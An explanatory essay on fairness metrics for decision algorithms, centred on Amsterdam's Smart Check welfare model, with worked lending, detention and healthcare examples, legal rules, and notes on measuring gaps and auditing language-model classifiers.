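| First model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone (the city's metric) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
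| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The burden on non-Dutch applicants was 1.29 times as heavy as that on Dutch applicants by the city's metric, and 1.7 times as heavy by the false positive rate. By the measure in the last row, the burden was heavier on Dutch applicants.

The figures also imply that only 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of the Dutch. If the city had lowered the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.70%, its metric would have been equal for both groups, but the model would still have flagged 34% of blameless non-Dutch applicants and 26% of blameless Dutch ones. Conversely, after the repair in the lending example, the bank approves 75% of good payers in each group but wrongly refuses 18.75% of all applicants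 in A and 12.5% of all applicants in B, so it would fail Amsterdam's test.

The city chose its metric because needless investigations harm people, and it wanted every group to bear an equal share of that burden. It rejected the measure in the last row because, in the city's view, that measure focused too much on the efficiency of the predictions and too little on their effect on vulnerable groups. The harm is a good reason to count wrongful investigations, but it does not settle what to divide them by. If the people with grounds to complain are those who did nothing wrong, the false positive rate seems the better measure. The city's metric spreads the burden over the whole group, so a group whose applications often contain errors can pass even if its blameless members run a higher risk than blameless people in any other group.

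The metric is easier to calculate than the false positive rate because the city needs only the results of investigating flagged applications. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged applicants were blameless.

### The first test and the reweighted model

In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and experts re-examined those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm, and found that they had erred in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women.

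That is odd for a model trained on the results of human investigations. One possible explanation is that caseworkers referred Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds. More of the Dutch people investigated would then have been blameless, and a model trained only on investigated people would have learned to treat characteristics common among Dutch applicants as signs of low risk. The published figures of 53% and 40% are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

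To remove the nationality gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western nationals who had deserved investigation and non-Western nationals who had not, and less weight to everyone else. A bank could do the same in the lending example by weighting repayers in group A by 0.83 and defaulters by 1.5, and repayers in group B by 1.25 and defaulters by 0.75. Each group would then have a weighted total of 750 repayers and 450 defaulters. Group membership would no longer help to predict repayment, and neither would any feature that mattered only as a stand-in for group membership.

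The 2016 repair adjusts a finished model's decisions. To use it, the city would have had to look up each applicant's nationality, which it had deliberately kept out of the model, and treat applicants differently because of it. Reweighting uses nationality only during training, and afterwards everyone faces the same threshold. But the repair directly equalizes error rates in the data used to design it. Reweighting only weakens an association in the training data, so the city had to run the new model to see whether the gap in wrongful flags had closed.

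The nationality gap had almost completely disappeared. In internal tests, the model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny. But the city had tried to correct only the nationality gap, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal figures for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes.

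The reliability of a flag also became more unequal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports overstates this kind of trade-off by describing it as mathematically guaranteed. Starting from the first model, the city could have kept its decisions about Dutch applicants and made those about non-Dutch applicants less accurate, until it flagged 34.58% of non-Dutch applicants and wrongly flagged 13.70%. That would have closed the gaps in flags, wrongful flags and reliability, and narrowed the gap in false positive rates from 18 points to 8. The incompatibility theorems do not imply that narrowing one gap must widen another, although a city that cares about accuracy will often find that it does.

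### The pilot

Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The caseworkers had erred against the same groups.

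The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised the threshold. The reversal of the nationality gap is harder to explain.

A change in the mix of applicants can reopen a gap between the groups even if the model treats each kind of person as before. The hypothetical model above wrongly flags 13.7% of each group when 40% of non-Dutch and 53% of Dutch applicants are blameless. If 95% of both groups were blameless, it would wrongly flag 32% of non-Dutch and 25% of Dutch applicants. The city's metric is especially sensitive to such changes because it depends on both the share of a group that is blameless and how often the model flags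 those people.

In this illustration the new gap hurts non-Dutch applicants, whereas the pilot's gap hurt Dutch ones, so something else must have contributed. The weights may have overcorrected. They were strong enough to cancel the bias the city had measured in applications from 2021 and 2022, so they would overcorrect if the bias was weaker among the 2023 applicants. The standard for deciding which applications deserved investigation may also have changed, since the city admitted that this decision was partly subjective.

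Some of the gap may also have been due to chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men and 17.1% of the women, a 22% difference. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in eleven even if the model treated men and women alike. The more people the model wrongly flagged, the stronger the evidence of unequal treatment a 22% difference would provide.

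The city's own account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more persuasive on bias because they had error counts for each group. However, the city ran those calculations for them and could not fully reproduce its earlier results. The comparison with caseworkers is even less reliable, because the sources conflict on how the pilot worked. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, while the journalists' joint story describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

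Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because it could not meet the condition of preventing unintended discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed the following April. By then the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte. No pilot could have provided certainty, since even a perfectly equal result among 1,600 people would not have ruled out a gap in the long run.

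### The objection that equal error rates could not answer

The Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare, had wanted the city to stop Smart Check much earlier. Its members were up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council first discussed Smart Check in the autumn of 2021, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The city's first test results came two months later, so the objection cannot have depended on them.

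The Council made one complaint about bias, that treating a person's age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. Its other complaints would apply even to a model with identical error rates in every group. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and the Council thought it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data in this way to find so few. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

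The city's metric measures how evenly wrongful investigations are spread across groups, so a model passes whether it wrongly flags 2% of each group or 20%. It therefore can't answer the Council's question about proportionality, which was whether the search justified wrongful investigations at all.

The city responded by removing age and using fewer variables, and Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the Council with "valuable input". To justify going ahead, the city argued in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also argued that better predictions would mean fewer needless investigations and therefore more proportionate checks. An employee would review each flag before anyone started a full investigation,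 and another would make the final decision about benefits. De Koning doubted that the Council would ever have agreed, because he thought there was too much emotion in the group about the benefits system.

Removing age met the first complaint. The argument about needless investigations is a serious reply to the second, because caseworkers already screen every application and make mistakes. But the argument works only if the model makes fewer mistakes than they do, and the pilot did not establish that. It also assumes that the city should keep looking for errors in much the same way. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, the burden of documenting every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of recipients. As for democratic control, the city council learned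 of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, and nobody asked it to vote.

De Zwart recommended ending the project in November 2023, partly because the city had not shown that it needed the algorithm enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reported in June that the human rights organisation went further and wanted a ban on all government use of risk-profiling algorithms.

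### What one pilot can settle

When the city stopped Smart Check, the decisions went back to caseworkers, whose errors it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen* (Gemeente Amsterdam), Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias because everyone has it. He planned to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. The random checks could provide the missing count of blameless people among those nobody suspects.

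The case is good evidence that choosing a metric involves more than picking a formula. Amsterdam also had to choose which groups to compare, and it corrected for nationality but never examined parenthood. It had to choose a standard of proof, and its demand for certainty did as much to end the project as the gaps did. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, thought that the many protocols had obscured political questions such as when profiling is justified. The city had published its own technical guidance, the *Fairness Handbook*, in 2022. But *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026) finds that lawyers and data scientists are still often unsure how far quantitative fairness methods match the legal test for discrimination.

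The pilot cannot show that a fair welfare algorithm is impossible, or that another metric would have served Amsterdam better. The city tested one model in one summer, with a threshold that was probably wrong, and nobody ran a version with equal false positive rates for comparison. Amsterdam's failure is known largely because the city checked for it, and there are few similar cases to set against it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use remain scarce, and Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

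Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, use the examples of Amsterdam and Rotterdam to argue for building a body of reasoned judgements about particular algorithms, somewhat as courts build case law. Like Binns, they regard the choice of a fairness metric as a question of values. A published judgement on Smart Check would not bind the next city, but that city's officials would at least have to explain why they measured wrongful investigations as a share of everyone in a group or only of those who had done nothing wrong.

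## How to choose a metric for a system in use

Officials who have to justify a choice like Amsterdam's will get little help from general principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the widely accepted principle of treating like cases alike supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute, since two defendants can be alike in what they go on to do or alike in their scores. Narrower questions are more useful, and the table lists six in an order that saves work. If the answer to the first is no, the others are unnecessary, and an unreliable record rules out most metrics before anyone has to debate their merits.

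| Question | Answer | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Should a prediction decide this at all? | No | No metric makes the system acceptable |
| What does each error do to the person? | Only a wrongful refusal does much harm | Favours equal opportunity |
| | Both errors do harm | Favours comparing both error rates, as equalized odds does |
| Is the recorded outcome trustworthy? | No | Rules out every metric that uses Y until someone finds a better record |
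| Why do base rates differ? | For harmless reasons | Favours a calibrated score and one threshold |
| | Because of injustice | Favours removing the cause, different thresholds or demographic parity |
| Is the good scarce? | No | Favours a minimum rate for every group over equality |
| | Yes | Strengthens the case for equality, since one group's loss is another's gain |
| Who may choose, and who was heard? | The law forbids the method | Rules it out |
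| | The people affected had no say | Reopens the earlier answers |

### Working through the questions

A bank can test whether it needs predictions by comparing its model with simpler policies. In the lending example, approving everybody would lose the bank 1,200, while its original decisions earn it 510, so it has a good reason to predict. But the bank might be able to afford free debt advice for every applicant, in which case it would need no predictions and there would be no error rates to compare.

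Which error rate matters depends on the harm each error does, and that harm can change while the score stays the same. Suppose a court in Broward County jailed everyone whom COMPAS rated higher-risk. By ProPublica's counts, it would wrongly jail 45% of the Black defendants who would not have reoffended and 24% of the white defendants who would not have. Now suppose the same rating brought an offer of housing or drug treatment instead. The people with a complaint would be those who reoffended without getting the offer, who make up 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white ones. The same errors would be worse for Black defendants in the first use and for white defendants in the second. How much weight to give what David Grant calls evidentiary unfairness also depends on how the score is used.

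If the recorded outcome Y is unreliable, so are equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration, because each of them uses Y. Demographic parity does not use Y, but choosing it still requires a reason to think that the groups should get a yes equally often.

Sometimes part of a gap has an acceptable explanation and part does not. Fairlearn describes a conditional form of demographic parity for such cases, which compares approval rates only among people who share some further characteristic D:

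Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = a, D = d} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | D = d}.

When the Berkeley admissions data were compared by department, only four of 85 departments showed bias against women, and six showed bias against men. But somebody has to decide that an applicant's choice of department is an acceptable explanation for differences in admission rates. A bank that compared loan applicants only within the same neighbourhood would be accepting whatever had led them to live there.

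Asking who was heard can expose a mistake in the earlier answers, though it does not determine which metric to use. For example, Amsterdam's Participation Council would have answered no to the first question.

### What the law has already decided

Legislators and regulators have already answered some of these questions. In American lending, the main rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, lenders generally may not take a protected trait into account in any system for evaluating creditworthiness, or consider race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. This rules out separate thresholds by race or sex, as well as the 2016 repair. Lenders may still use otherwise barred information in a self-test to measure a gap between groups,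 but they may not close the gap by treating the groups differently.

The rules on age are looser. Lenders may favour applicants aged 62 or over, and a statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as it does not count old age against anyone. A lender may therefore lawfully set a more lenient threshold for older applicants but not for women, a difference that no fairness metric explains.

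Regulation B also used to contain an "effects test" for disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, traces the wording to 1977. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau issued a rule on April 22, 2026 that removed the test, taking the position that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule also stopped for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility for special purpose credit programmes, which had been an exception to the general ban.

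The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in May. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on July 21, and that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has interpreted to allow disparate-impact claims, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026) notes.

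The CFPB's official interpretation still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected trait, if a lender designs or applies them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people. That prohibition could cover attempts to narrow a gap between groups. A lender seems safe if it adds rent payments to its model because they predict repayment, but may not be if it adds them to approve more people in group B. The position of a lender with both motives is unclear.

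In American employment law, the four-fifths rule compares selection rates, so an employer can satisfy equal opportunity and still break the rule. If the bank's applicants were job applicants, lowering group A's true positive rate to 70% would make it equal to B's, but B's selection rate would still be only 75% of A's. Correcting a ratio after the fact also has risks. Fairlearn cites the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which a city had tried to correct for disparate impact by discarding the results of a promotion test for firefighters. The court ruled for the firefighters who had done well on the test.

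Federal pressure to use such ratios has weakened. According to the NCLC, an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The order does not bind courts or cities. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and those audits also compare selection rates.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but it does not specify which metric to use. Developers must look for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. Their data practices must also cover their assumptions about what the data measure, which amounts to asking whether the recorded outcome is trustworthy. High-risk systems include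 those used for credit scoring and those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and healthcare.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private bank could therefore keep using an unchanged credit model indefinitely without meeting these duties.

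The same law makes it easier to measure gaps. Developers and users of AI systems may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data are not enough. The original Act gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the extension with the example of scoring tools for public permits, whose biases can exclude groups from public services. The data must be deleted once the bias has been corrected, so a bank that wants to check a system in use again a year later may have to collect them again.

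### A loan

The bank has a good reason to predict who will repay, and past repayment is a reasonable record to use unless the bank's own terms caused the defaults. If higher charges caused 120 of the defaults in group B, the bank should first charge both groups the same. Refusals and defaults can both hurt applicants, but equal opportunity does not account for defaults. A bank with money to lend can approve one person without refusing another, which favours a minimum true positive rate over strict equality.

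Suppose the bank is American, the groups are racial, and the bank uses the four-valued score. It would then have to apply one threshold to everyone. The table shows what this restriction costs if the bank loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

| Policy | True positive rate, A / B | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Approve scores of 60% and above | 90% / 70% | 510 |
| Approve scores of 40% and above | 98% / 86% | −78 |
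| Approve scores of 40% and above in B only | 90% / 86% | 174 |

Lowering the threshold for everyone narrows the gap from 20 points to 12 but turns the bank's profit into a loss. Lowering it for group B alone would narrow the gap to four points and keep the bank profitable, but it is unlawful. The ban on considering race therefore makes the gap more expensive to narrow.

It is also doubtful that the new borrowers would benefit. Using the credit score changes from Liu and colleagues' simulation, a borrower with a 40% chance of repaying loses 60 points on average. The bank would do better to look for information that shows which applicants with a score of 40% would repay. In the meantime, it can apply one threshold to a calibrated score, measure the true positive rate in each group, and investigate if either rate falls below a minimum set in advance.

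### Pretrial detention

The hardest question about detention before trial is whether to use predictions at all, since no court has convicted the defendants. If Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson are right that no existing tool is good enough, the choice of metric does not matter.

A court that uses a risk score anyway has poor data for evaluating it. The data cover arrests rather than crimes, and nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released. Policing and disadvantage may both contribute to the difference in base rates between groups. A mistaken release can also harm a victim, and a comparison of defendants doesn't count that harm.

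Release is not scarce, since a court can free one defendant without jailing another. The overall rate of wrongful detention therefore deserves attention before the gap between groups. Among the people in ProPublica's data who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 1,154 of 3,283 as higher-risk, or 35%. A court that detained everyone with that rating would wrongly detain those 1,154 people. Equalising the rate at 35% for Black and white defendants would close the gap but leave the total the same.

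A better rule would set a maximum rate of wrongful detention for every group and let the court meet it only by detaining fewer people. The court could not verify that rate exactly with such a record, but it could measure the rate among defendants it had released after a high rating. Demographic parity avoids the problem with the record, but a court could satisfy it by jailing more white defendants, which would help nobody. Calibration is still useful for checking whether judges can read a score in the same way for each group.

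### Extra medical care

A hospital that chooses patients for extra nursing may not need a forecast, because the severity of a patient's illness is largely a present fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes algorithms that report present facts from those that predict future events. The program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied went wrong by predicting spending, so the first step is to replace spending with a measure of illness.

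If a hospital overlooks a sick patient, that patient loses care, whereas a healthy patient selected by mistake loses little but takes a place that somebody else needed. This favours equal opportunity, with Y = 1 meaning that a patient needs the care. Demographic parity would be a bad choice if one group is sicker, because selecting the same proportion of each group would leave more of the sicker group's patients without help. The cause of the difference between the groups matters less than it does in lending, because illness gives patients a claim to care, whatever caused it.

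Equal opportunity treats everyone with Y = 1 as having the same claim to a place, which is a weakness when places are scarce and some patients need care more urgently than others. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients who need care, 60 in the first group and 40 in the second are in danger of dying, and the hospital has 100 places. If it selects everyone in danger, it helps 60% of the patients in need in the first group and 40% in the second, which violates equal opportunity. To satisfy the metric, it would have to take ten places from patients in danger in the first group and give them to less urgent patients in the second. The hospital should instead compare patients with the same level of need. On that comparison, selecting everyone in danger treats the groups equally.

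### Moral choices hidden in published guides

Fairlearn sensibly advises starting with the harms that real people may suffer. It recommends equalized odds if the historical data are free of bias and false positives and false negatives matter about equally, and equal opportunity if extra false positives are much less likely to cause harm than missed true positives. This advice does not settle whose harm counts. In the lending example, a default costs the bank three times what a repaid loan earns, but it may cost the borrower more or less than that, and the bank and the borrower may favour different metrics.

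Using Fairlearn to summarise equalized odds in one number involves another moral choice. The software calculates the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, and returns the larger. In the lending example both gaps are 20 points. If the bank raised B's true positive rate to 90% by reversing refusals at random, the first gap would close but the second would grow to 33 points. Fairlearn's result would therefore rise from 20 to 33 points, indicating that the bank had become less fair. That conclusion is right only if a point in one gap matters as much as a point in the other.

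Fairlearn also describes equalized odds as stricter than demographic parity, which is a mistake because neither criterion implies the other. After the repair, the bank satisfied equalized odds, but its approval rates still differed between groups by more than ten points.

Google's *Fairness*, a lesson for developers, illustrates equal opportunity with a college that admits 14 of 35 qualified students from a majority group and 6 of 15 from a minority, or 40% of each. Because the college admits no unqualified students, its decisions also satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity. A developer could easily miss from this example that these metrics usually conflict.

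Google says that equal opportunity suits cases with a "clear-cut preferred label", such as "qualified for admission". Deciding who counts as qualified is a moral choice. A college that counts only test scores and one that allows for adversity would label different students as qualified, yet both could satisfy the metric by their own definitions.

A second example from Google shows that a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Doing so appears harmless there because the groups' base rates are close, at 28% and 25%. In the lending example, the bank could approve 70% of good payers and 57.5% of all applicants in each group, but it would then approve 20% of defaulters in A and 45% in B.

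Some evaluators report every metric instead of choosing one. Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan's thesis, *Designing for Ethical AI* (2025), does this for eight tools that build hiring models automatically. (This is not the Narayanan of the fairness textbook.) Reporting every metric is reasonable for an audit, because it stops a vendor from publishing only the flattering figure. An employer still has to decide which gap to act on. Narayanan found that most of the tools displayed final figures without explaining what had caused a bias, so their users have little to base that decision on.

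### How precisely a gap can be measured

Even a well-chosen metric is only an estimate. If p_A and p_B are the measured true positive rates and n_A and n_B are the numbers of qualified people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is roughly

1.96 × √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B].

With 100 qualified people in each group and rates near 75%, the margin of error on the gap between the rates is 12 points. Reducing it to five points requires about 580 qualified people per group. These counts include only qualified people whose outcomes are known, so if one applicant in ten is qualified, even a 12-point margin requires 1,000 applicants per group. In the lending example, the margin is about four points, so the 20-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The equal rates in Google's example are much less certain, because the margin would be about 30 points if its students were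 a sample from a larger pool.

A small test can easily miss a real gap. If each group has 100 qualified people and the actual true positive rates are 80% and 70%, the usual test at the 5% level detects the difference less than 40% of the time. Testing many groups can also turn up gaps that don't exist, according to Fairlearn. An auditor who makes ten independent comparisons where there are no gaps has a 40% chance of finding at least one at that level. The simplest correction for this widens the margin of error in the first example from 12 percentage points to about 17.

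The burden of proof can decide the result when groups are small. A critic who must prove that a gap exists needs a confidence interval that excludes zero, while a bank that must prove its gap is below five points needs one that lies entirely within five points of zero. With 100 people per group and a true gap of three points, both will usually fail. Amsterdam's demand for certainty put the whole burden on anyone defending the algorithm. Whoever commissions a test should decide on the largest acceptable gap and the standard of proof before seeing the results.

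### When base rates change

Some metrics are more sensitive than others to a change in the mix of applicants. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) studied one kind of change, in which each group's base rate moves but the distribution of features among its repayers, and among its defaulters, stays the same. They prove that this change doesn't affect a fixed classifier's true and false positive rates within each group, so a classifier that satisfied equal opportunity or equalized odds before the change still satisfies it afterwards.

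Approval rates do not have this stability. With π as the base rate, a group's approval rate is

π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

so it moves by the change in π multiplied by TPR − FPR. Demographic parity survives only if this product is the same in every group, which would usually be a coincidence. Predictive parity can fail too, because repayment among the approved also depends on π.

Suppose that after the bank has repaired its decisions, the base rate in group B falls from 50% to 40%, while A's stays at 75% and both groups keep their repaired error rates. B's approval rate falls from 54% to 50%, and repayment among its approved applicants falls from 69% to 60%. An audit of equalized odds would detect neither change. Asiaee and Aryan call this robustness attractive, and it does save work, but the bank also needs a measure that would detect such changes.

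The result also depends on the bank leaving the classifier unchanged, which a sensible bank would not do. After the fall, applicants in B with a score of 60% have a 50% chance of repaying, and those with a score of 40% have a 31% chance. If the bank corrected the scores and kept a threshold of 50% for everyone, any further fall would put the applicants who had scored 60% below the threshold. The bank would then approve only 48% of B's good payers, down from 70% under its original decisions.

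The assumption about features is more plausible for some changes than for others. A disease may produce the same symptoms however many people catch it. But in a recession, people with excellent credit records lose their jobs and default, so defaulters start to look more like repayers and the false positive rate rises. Asiaee and Aryan tested their theory on synthetic and partly synthetic data. They also offer a method that estimates the new base rates without new outcome data, corrects the scores and resets the group thresholds to restore demographic parity. The method relies on the same assumption, and American lenders could not legally use its group thresholds for race or sex.

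### Language models as classifiers

An employer can now ask a language model to accept or reject applications without training a model of its own. The answer is still a decision Ŷ, and an auditor can count its errors in the usual way if the outcomes are known, which they seldom are. Experiments with invented résumés, such as Chen and Xiao's, can show whether a model treats matched candidates differently, but not its true positive rate, because invented candidates never do the job. An employer could test the model on its own staff, whose performance it has recorded, but that would leave out everyone the employer had refused to hire.

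A difference in scores does indicate how many decisions might change. If 2% of candidates fall within each point around the cut-off, a difference of 0.13 points, the upper limit in Chen and Xiao's experiment, would change about one decision in 385. This small effect is reassuring about those models and résumés, but it does not show how often good candidates from either group are rejected.

Language models make it easy to repeat a test, which can give a false sense of precision. Running a model 1,000 times on the same 100 qualified candidates shows how consistent its answers are for those candidates, but doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only 100 of them. The stability that Asiaee and Aryan proved doesn't help when a supplier updates the model or an employer rewrites the instructions, because either change creates a new classifier whose error rates have to be measured again.
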